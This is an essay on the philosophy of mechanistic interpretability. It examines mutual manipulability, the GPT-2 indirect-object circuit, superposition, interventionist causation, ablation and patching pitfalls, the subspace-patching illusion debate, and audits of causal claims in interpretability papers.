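A network contains many components that do something during a run, and a researcher needs a way to tell which of them belong to the mechanism of a particular behaviour. Carl Craver proposed the best-known test, mutual manipulability, in 2007. A part belongs to the mechanism of a phenomenon if

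1. changing the part changes the phenomenon, and
2. changing the phenomenon changes the part.

When the test is applied to forming memories, the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, passes both halves. Damage to it stops people from forming new memories, and it becomes more active when they memorise something. The heart passes only the first half. Stopping it would stop a person from memorising anything, but memorising hardly changes how the heart works. A region that merely becomes active alongside the relevant ones passes only the second half.

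Ablation and activation patching test whether changing a component changes the network's behaviour. To test whether the component's activity also changes with the behaviour, a researcher compares its activations on texts that call for the behaviour with its activations on texts that don't. This comparison helps to exclude the network's rescaling steps, which Woodward's account of explanation included. They do much the same job on every text, so they look more like the heart, which supports memory only by keeping the whole brain alive, than the hippocampus.

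In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that the test is incoherent. Craver had adopted Woodward's idea of an intervention, which requires the experimenter to change one thing and affect the other only through it. But forming a memory consists in the hippocampus and other regions doing their work, so anything that changes how the memory forms also directly changes some of these regions. Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention that directly affects more than one thing in this way fat-handed. If every intervention on a whole is fat-handed, nobody can carry out the second half of the test, so nothing can pass it.

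Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experimenters never needed to manipulate the whole. In the second kind of experiment, a psychologist gives someone a list of words. The list causes activity in the hippocampus, which later causes the person to recall the words. On this account, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and output, which involves only ordinary causes that come before their effects. Beate Krickel had defended something closer to the original test in 2018 by dividing the phenomenon into stages. An early stage of the whole can cause a later change in a part without conflicting with Woodward's definition. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2017) instead argued that if nobody can find a way to change a whole without also changing certain parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of those parts.

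The 2021 reply suits neural networks because researchers set the input and read the output. However, it is too broad, since nearly every component of a transformer lies between input and output in this sense. The definition does not specify how large a contribution must be to count, so researchers have to decide that themselves.

The experiments can also mislead. Siegel and Craver give the case of a patient who loses an ability after surgeons remove a brain region, but the cause is swelling in the region next to it. A brain region may become active during a task only because it receives signals from the regions that perform the task.

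### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small remains a landmark, though the result is old and the model is small, because they explained so many of the circuit's parts and tested the whole. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, which here is the person who receives the drink. They built their sentences from 15 templates, varying the names, places and objects.

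To measure the behaviour they used the scores, called logits, that the network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Their measure F is the average gap

F = score of "Mary" − score of "John".

Across 100,000 sentences, the gap averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

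They explained this with a three-step procedure: find the names in the text, rule out any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads, out of 144 in GPT-2 Small, into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Add information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
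| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that information to signal the repetition too |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn later heads away from "John" (S stands for "subject") |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
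| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names when researchers ablate the name movers |

Separate experiments supported several of these descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads by replacing the heads' outputs with values from sentences in which no name occurs twice. The name movers then attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads normally turn them away from the repeated name.

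The researchers judged the circuit as a whole by three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, run with every head outside the circuit set to its average value.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone behaves like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The difference was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the original gap, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it.

Completeness asks whether the circuit has left out anything important. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

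|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small.

If the model can still do the task without a set of heads K but the circuit can't, the model must have other heads outside the circuit that do the same work. The circuit matched the model closely when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for sets whose removal would separate the two, they found some on which the model and the circuit differed widely. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, was about as faithful as the full one but clearly less complete, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be missing parts.

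Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be necessary. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v and K together gives a noticeably different gap than removing K alone. Every head met this criterion, though for some the change was only a few per cent of the original gap.

Later work has supported the list of heads better than the account of what they do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. About 78 per cent of its heads also belonged to the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one of the puzzling negative heads, using evidence that the 15 templates alone could not have provided. On ordinary text, the head lowers the score of a word that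 has appeared before and that earlier layers predict, which keeps the model from repeating words with too much confidence.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the sentences so that both names occur twice. The three-step procedure should then fail, because it rules out both names. But the circuit generalised to these sentences, using all the same heads and some additional connections. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, for example on whether they remove whole heads or single connections. The 87 per cent figure is therefore partly a result of the ablation method.

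### A mechanism or a sketch of one

The definitions first require a phenomenon, and the circuit has one if the claim about it is read narrowly. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small's preference for one name over another in sentences of a few forms. The experiments do not show that the model has the grammatical ability that "identifying indirect objects" suggests.

It also has parts, since the network's design already divides it into heads. But the list of parts isn't complete, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running as usual and did not explain any work they do for this task. The negative heads make the model worse at the task, but they count as parts by Craver's test because ablating them changes the phenomenon. Someone who wants the parts to be responsible for the phenomenon might object, but brakes help a car travel at a steady speed even though they slow it down.

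The first half of the test can be misleading for the name movers. When the researchers ablated all three, the gap shrank by only about 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. A researcher who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the name movers don't belong to the mechanism.

The description is weakest on activities. The table has a verb for every class, and "copy" is well supported for the name movers because each head's output nearly always raises the score of whichever name it attends to. The verb for the S-inhibition heads is vaguer. Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser degree, which name it is, but they didn't explain every step from the weights. The sentences with two repeated names also show that "rule out any name that occurs twice" cannot be the whole description.

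The philosopher Lauren Ross contrasts mechanisms with pathways. Describing a pathway shows that one thing leads to another, as a map shows which roads connect two towns. Describing a mechanism also explains how. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein cites Ross's example of metabolic pathways, which biologists often describe without the chemistry of each step. Parts of the indirect-object circuit are closer to pathways than to mechanisms.

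The circuit is well organised across classes of heads. Their order matters because the name movers can't avoid "John" until earlier heads have signalled the repetition. Heads within a class are less organised. The three name movers, for example, add their contributions to the same running total, much as grains add to the mass of a sandpile.

Regularity holds within the templates, where the model almost always gives the right name the higher probability. The later studies only partly establish whether the heads work the same way on other texts.

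The circuit is therefore best described as a sketch of a mechanism, a description with acknowledged gaps where parts or activities should be. The three-step procedure alone would only describe how the task might be done, and anyone could have written it without examining the model. Wang and colleagues went further by tying each step to particular heads and showing that changing those heads changes the answer. But nobody has rebuilt this circuit by hand, as Olah's group did with the curve detectors, and doing so would be hard until the activities are clearer.

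### Parts that overlap

Describing a system's parts assumes that the system can be divided. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the usual account of how systems divide in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists his work among the sources of the mechanist view. A system is nearly decomposable if its components form groups and interact more strongly within their group than with anything outside it. In the body, for example, liver cells interact mostly with one another, and the liver affects other organs through a few channels such as the blood.

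Neural networks seem to violate this condition. Every head in a transformer reads a running total to which all the earlier layers have added. Networks also appear to store more features than they have room to keep apart, an arrangement called superposition. In GPT-2 Small, each token's list has 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the network uses more features than that, some directions must overlap. Suppose the list is a sum of directions φ of length one with strengths α. A later component that reads off feature i then gets

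φᵢ · h = αᵢ + Σ αⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ), summed over the other features j.

The first term is what the component needs. The rest is interference from the other features, where φᵢ · φⱼ measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. In this picture, changing one feature also slightly changes the values that later components read for other features.

The same formula shows why the problem may be manageable. If ten other features are active at strength one and each overlap has magnitude 0.05, the interference is at most 0.5, and usually much less because positive and negative errors partly cancel. When only a few features are active at a time, features can be nearly separate even though their directions overlap. The network would then be nearly decomposable into features but not into neurons.

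In a general reply of this kind, Kästner and Crook deny that the parts of a mechanism have to be neurons or layers. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and think researchers can find out how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it. Rabiza describes one attempt, in which researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to divide a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. But this does not show that the features meet Simon's condition, which concerns how strongly the parts interact. A feature with a clear label might still interact strongly with hundreds of others.

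Hochstein discusses a similar objection by Michael Silberstein, who argues that brains do not divide into parts with fixed locations and roles. Hochstein replies that decomposition and localisation are methods for studying a mechanism, and that the mechanism itself may have parts that are spread out or change with context. This answers the objection to the definition of a mechanism, but it helps researchers less, because they still need the methods to work. The faithfulness test offers some evidence that they do in this case. Most of the behaviour survived when the other heads were set to their averages, which should not have happened if the indirect-object heads depended strongly on the details of all the others.

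### Whether a computation has causes

A neural network is a mathematical function, and functions do not cause anything. Squaring 3 gives 9, but 3 doesn't cause 9. One could conclude that causes and activities exist only in the computer chips, and that "this head copies the name" is at best a figure of speech.

Rabiza takes this seriously because strict mechanists want an explanation to include every relevant part without gaps, and a list of matrix multiplications leaves out the hardware. Except on some unusual chips, no physical object corresponds to a neuron of the network. Name movers and other attention heads are not separate parts of the chip either, since the same circuits compute one head after another, or many at once. Some fast programs never store the full table of attention shares in memory.

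Rabiza has two replies. The first is that a description of the network is a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the hardware. The sketch still limits the hardware, because any machine that runs the network must have states distinct enough to carry the numbers and must change them according to the right rules. The second reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, whose parts are defined by what they do. Rabiza borrows an example from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, and what these parts do explains what the machine computes, whatever they are made of.

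The physical details sometimes matter. A self-driving car may fail to brake because its processor is too slow, and a description of the network alone will not explain that failure. But processor speed does not explain why GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

Piccinini's example does not fully answer the objection, because a Turing machine that nobody has built doesn't cause anything either. The function that GPT-2 Small computes is abstract and doesn't happen at any particular time, but a run of it takes place on a machine at a certain time. Engineers have arranged for physical states of that machine, such as voltages, to represent the numbers in the run. When a researcher ablates a head, the program puts the machine into different states, and the machine prints a different word. This is an ordinary causal process, even though the researcher describes it in terms of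 heads.

Whether the head itself is a cause depends on the theory of causation. On Wesley Salmon's later view, causes exchange physical quantities such as energy, so the causes would be in the electronics. Woodward requires only that changing one thing changes another in the right conditions. The value of a head meets this requirement on any machine that runs the network correctly. Machamer and colleagues add that an explanation may stop at whatever activities a field treats as basic. Few biologists, for example, explain things in terms of quarks. In interpretability, adding and multiplying numbers are plausible basic activities. But to use words such as "copy" and "inhibit", a researcher also has to show that the arithmetic amounts to copying or inhibiting.

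### If everything is a mechanism

The replies so far have loosened the definition of a mechanism. Parts can overlap and spread across a network, and they need not correspond to any piece of hardware. Hochstein considers the worry that such a loose definition would make everything a mechanism, so calling something a mechanism would be uninformative. Even a flowing liquid might qualify, though its molecules can trade places without affecting the flow. Silberstein likewise sees little left to distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other causal one once mechanists stop requiring separate parts with separate locations.

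Hochstein thinks the worry is overblown. Almost everything in nature changes over time, so almost everything is a dynamical system, but equations of motion are still informative because most of them are wrong about any given system. He also recalls the old joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying instead that opium causes sleep is true but not very informative. We learn much more from an account of how its chemicals act on the body, however broadly we define "mechanism".

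The reply works, but it makes finding a mechanism less of an achievement for interpretability. If the definition excludes almost nothing, "GPT-2 Small has a mechanism for choosing the name" is hardly a discovery, since something inside the model must produce the choice. The discovery is the particular description of which heads take part, what they do and in what order. A description can include entities, activities and organisation and still be false. An example is the claim that the name movers detect the repetition and the duplicate token heads copy the name. This is false because the duplicate token heads act at the second "John", before the model reaches the position where it needs a name.

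## What intervening on a network shows about causes

To learn what a component does, researchers usually change it and watch the output. Interventionism is the theory of causation that best fits this practice, and it also underlies Woodward's account of explanation. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in some circumstances. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm.

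Not every way of changing X is an intervention in this sense. Suppose a researcher takes some action I to find out whether X causes Y. Woodward's conditions, slightly simplified, are that

1. I causes X to take its new value;
2. I overrides everything else that normally determines X;
3. if I affects Y at all, it does so only through X;
4. I is independent of any other cause of Y that does not work through X.

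A drug trial breaks the third condition if taking a pill makes patients hopeful and hope speeds recovery. It breaks the fourth if doctors give the drug mainly to patients who were healthier to begin with.

Overwriting an activation meets these conditions more easily than almost any experiment in medicine. The program inserts the new number regardless of what the earlier layers computed, only that number changes, and the researcher chooses it. But the conditions are met only for the variable that the researcher overwrote, which is a list of numbers. Claims in interpretability are usually about something else, such as the model's information about which state Dallas is in. If the same numbers also carry information about the topic of the sentence, overwriting them changes both, which violates the condition that the intervention change only the variable the claim is about.

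### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three kinds, which he pictures as rungs of a ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the model's activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

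On the bottom rung, association, a researcher asks whether the activations go together with refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations h, then h and refusal are correlated. The researcher may say that refusal can be predicted from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might track something else, such as violent words, that influences both h and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found no correlation between how well a probe predicts a property and how much the model's performance depends on that property.

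Intervention is the middle rung. The researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃ and compares

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y),

where "do" marks a value that somebody set, as opposed to one that merely occurred. A steering test is an example. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse more often, then intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not follow that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that steering will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions might work as well.

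A counterfactual question is about a single case. Suppose that the model complied with a harmful prompt x₀. The researcher looks for a value h̃ that would have made it refuse, so that

y[h ← h̃](x₀) = 1.

If there is a refusal, the change would have caused it on this run. To extend the conclusion to other prompts, the researcher needs a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one, and that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for activations. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a network with random sampling switched off gives the same output for the same prompt, so a researcher can rerun the prompt with h̃ in place and observe the result. Counterfactuals about concepts are still hard to verify. To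 find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which activations amount to recognising harm.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component may carry only part of the influence that an input has on the output. Let z be the output score of interest, x the original input, x′ the alternative, and S a component. Write z(x; S ← S(x′)) for the score when the network runs on x with S set to the value it takes on x′. Then

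total effect = z(x′) − z(x),

indirect effect through S = z(x; S ← S(x′)) − z(x),

direct effect = z(x′; S ← S(x)) − z(x).

The direct effect is the part of the effect that reaches the output without going through S. Activation patching measures the indirect effect for one pair of inputs, and researchers average over many pairs to estimate it for a task. Patching S's activation from the original input into the run on the alternative input gives the direct effect.

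Suppose z, the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin", is −4 for the Dallas sentence and 4 for the Oakland sentence. The total effect is 8. If patching one head's Oakland value into the Dallas run raises z to −1, the indirect effect is 3. If z is 2 when the Oakland sentence runs with the head held at its Dallas value, the direct effect is 6. These add up to 9, not 8, because the head's contribution depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The two effects would always sum to the total in a network that only computed weighted sums. The claim that "three eighths of the effect goes through this head" is therefore true only relative to the state of the rest of the network.

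An ablation compares z(x) with the score when S has a fixed value, and the choice of value matters a great deal. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Imagine a head that adds 5 to the score of "is" after "The manager", 3 after "The managers", and 4 on average over ordinary text. Its measured contribution to "is" after "The manager" is then

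- 5 if the researcher sets it to zero,
- 1 if they set it to its average,
- 2 if they patch in its value from "The managers".

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures the loss if the head added nothing, the second how far this text departs from typical text, and the third how much the difference between singular and plural matters. Patching also misses whatever the two inputs share. A head that detects that a verb comes next would have the same value on both inputs, so its patching score would be zero even if the model needed it.

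Mueller considers setting a component to zero unprincipled unless zero is its resting value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Setting components to their average activations can be odd too. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, which no input produces.

### Components that cover for one another

Researchers often infer from a failed ablation that a component does not matter. The following example shows why this is unsafe. Let the output score be

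y = 3 × max(a, b), with a = b = 1.

When *a* and *b* are both on, the score is 3. Removing either one alone leaves it at 3, because the other is still on, while removing both brings it to 0. But if a researcher starts with both off and restores only *a*, the score rises to 3. Philosophers call this overdetermination, since each of the two causes would have been enough without the other.

Suppose the example is changed only so that b switches on when a is off, and not otherwise. In a normal run a = 1 and b = 0, and the score is again 3. If a is removed, b switches on and the score stays at 3. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it.

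| Experiment | Score under overdetermination | Score under preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 3 |
| Remove a | 3 | 3 |
| Remove b | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both, then restore a alone | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both, then restore b alone | 3 | 3 |
| Remove a and hold b at its normal value | 3 | 0 |

Removing a component from a working run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it to a broken run tests whether it is sufficient. Here a and b each score 0 on the tests of necessity and the full 3 on the tests of sufficiency. Only the experiment in the last row distinguishes the two cases, because it stops the backup from reacting.

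In philosophy and law, such cases are a standard objection to the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives the example of Jane and Julie, who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Bob would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so by this test neither of them killed him. Joseph Halpern's definition fixes the test by letting us hold some variables at their actual values and change several others together, as long as changing fewer of them would not alter the outcome. Under this definition, a and b are joint causes in overdetermination and only a is a cause in preemption, which seems right.

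Halpern's definition, however, has the strange consequence that whether one person caused an outcome can depend on what someone else could have done. Suppose one dose is lethal, and Jane gives Bob half a dose while Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane does not count as a cause of the death. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane does count, because both women would have had to act differently for Bob to live. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status should not depend on Julie's options, and prefers to speak of causal contributions. In a network, the replacement value chosen for one component can likewise decide whether another component is a cause. Suppose a feature is active whenever a + b is at least 1, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. If a researcher replaces b with zero, the feature turns off, so b alone accounts for it. If they replace b with an average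 of 0.5, the feature stays active unless they also remove a, so both count as causes.

Language models contain backups, such as the heads that take over when researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Mueller counts this as preemption, along with the "Hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023, in which later, normally inactive components compensate for an ablated one. Researchers call such compensation self-repair, and it can happen without a backup. For example, if an ablation removes a prediction that McDougall and colleagues' negative head would have suppressed, the head suppresses less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

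Mueller writes that a simple ablation would find the main component in such a case and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, removing either component alone has no effect. However, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components in these models have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one makes a measurable difference.

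Mueller's remedy is to ablate components when they are active, activate them when they are not, and test sets of components. The number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, one of which is the name movers.

### Causal dependence is not transitive

A may not influence C even if a circuit diagram has arrows from A to B and from B to C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

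A shorter example uses arithmetic. Let b = a, c = a and y = b − c. Changing a changes b, and changing b alone changes y. But changing a leaves y at zero, because its effects through b and c cancel.

Halpern proved that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A provided that A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C runs through B. Mueller thinks that neurons, heads and features will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also influence B and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers. Every path might run through the whole list of numbers at the end of a layer, but that list is too coarse to interpret. In the Dallas example, therefore, it is the experiment suppressing the Dallas features that shows they influence the answer, since the arrows alone would not show this.

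Requiring every component to affect the final output creates the opposite problem, because it can leave out steps that explain where a component comes from. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit by which Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. It included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", with no arrows leading into it. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target in place of the final output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original method had dropped these steps because their effect on the final answer was too small. But keeping every such local dependence would make the diagram too large to understand.

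### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often think that a piece of information occupies just one direction in a component's activations, so they patch only that direction. If h and h′ are the component's activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length one, the patched activations are

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

This changes how strongly v is present and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Researchers can find v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch produces the output they want.

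Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by a route the network does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first component, h₁, varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

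Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried the input. But the patch leaves h₃ unchanged. It activates h₂, which is normally dormant, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two inputs in h₁, which is disconnected from the output.

They then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They trained two directions to carry information about which name came first, one inside the MLP of a middle layer and one in the running total just after it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the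 wrong name.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, the three patches agree fairly well. In the MLP, patching the learned direction has a large effect, but most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that the rest of the network doesn't use is removed. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and that the direction in the running total was not. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect. A random layer can hardly have learned to represent the order of names.

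Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the small network, they removed that part from the direction (0, 0, 1), which everybody agrees carries the input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so testing a direction this way would reject a correct one.

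This calculation depends on whether we rescale the good direction after removing its disconnected part, which leaves it shorter than one. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger, but it removes the drop. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's result. Either way, the test cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the running total.

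Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch made GPT-2 Small choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often combine several components, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained directions to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do no more than produce one answer.

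The two groups agree on most of the numbers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their patches to the running total flipped the model's answer in about 70 per cent of cases, and their patches to the MLP did so in 4 per cent. The groups disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. The MLP result is a discovery about the network if the claim is that changing this direction changes the output. It is misleading as support for the claim that the model uses this direction to keep track of the names, because patching the whole MLP does not move the answer the same way. To make that second claim, researchers need to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole component.

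That comparison would be complicated if the MLP contained two directions that both carry the information and cancel each other out, like the two routes in y = b − c. The MLP as a whole would then have no effect, even though each direction did. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, because they expect to find directions that seem to carry information in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

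### Activations the network never produces

In the small network, the patched activations were (3, 2, 1). No input can produce them, since h₂ is zero on every input. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs can produce. That is true when a researcher replaces the whole list with the activations from another input, but not always when the patch is along one direction.

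Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how far such patches can go beyond normal behaviour. They found that patching a learned direction often had a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contained it. On CausalGym, a set of tests for such methods, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation.

They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect. In the small network, the effects add up exactly. Patching from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4 along (0, 0, 1), raises it by 4 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and lowers it by 4 along (1, −1, 0)/√2. These effects sum to 4, the total effect of changing the input.

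In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B completed a movie review with "terrible" or "great". Patching one learned direction in the last activations before the output moved the score three times as far as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The patched model was more confident than the unpatched model was on either review.

To find out whether the network or the method caused the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal. The usual goal rewards a direction for having a larger effect, without limit. In tests on fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the total effect of the input. Deeper inside the networks, the usual method also found directions with significant effects at places where patching everything had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore not by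 itself better evidence that a researcher has found the right direction.

Whether unnatural activations matter depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to control a model may not care whether steering takes it into states it never reaches by itself. But one who wants to explain what the model does on ordinary text has to care, because studying those states can reveal something true about the model but little about how it normally works. Patching whole components with values from real inputs reduces the problem, though it can still combine values that never occur together.

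### An audit of causal claims

Experiments like these support a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which economists and statisticians call identification assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the tested components account for all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the score measures the behaviour being studied. They contrast these assumptions with validation metrics such as faithfulness, which measure how well a proposed account fits the experiments but do not show that the assumptions hold.

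Their audit also recorded how papers without a section on such assumptions handled the issue. One coder read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. Six discussed some assumptions in passing and four stated none. None of the ten tested an assumption directly, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a validation metric as if it established the cause, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, distinguished the metric from proof of the cause, and both were written to expose failures of existing methods.

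Of the 30 records in the sample, 19 replaced an assumption with a metric under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one. Papers on activation patching did this least often, with two out of seven under the strict rule, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu suggest that the debate about illusions has made researchers who use patching more careful. The counts are rough. The two coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is only slightly better than chance after adjusting for how often they used each label (κ = 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

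Some of Lin and Liu's individual verdicts are also open to dispute. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed their completeness criterion for some sets of heads. That criterion looks like a test that could have refuted their claims, but Lin and Liu record no such test.

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to the audit. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the experiments behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A typical case is a patching result described as "the circuit". They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings.

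Lin and Liu ask authors who use causal language to do five things:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

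They do not estimate how much work this would take, but most of it would be writing a page or so. The fourth demand can take just as little work, because authors can meet it by describing a possible refutation without looking for one. Actual tests vary widely in how much work they need. Checking a learned direction against the whole component takes one more round of patching, whereas ruling out every backup among the heads of even a small model would take far more runs than anyone could carry out. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may paste in a standard paragraph, and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate.

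## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Patching experiments can show that a group of neurons affects a network's answer. Researchers often go further and claim that the network follows a particular procedure, such as "find the state, then find its capital". Whether that claim is true depends on what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm, a question philosophers were debating decades before anyone tried to interpret a language model.

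### A rock that runs a program

On the simplest account, a system carries out a computation if we can match its states, in order, to the states of the computation. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every second. If we label its states in the first and third seconds A and those in the second and fourth B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. On this account, it has run the program, and with other labels it would have run any other four-step program.

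Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made arguments of this kind famous. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call them triviality arguments, because they imply that it is trivially true that a system computes something. If almost everything carries out almost every computation, then saying that a calculator adds does not explain why it, unlike a rock, gives correct sums.

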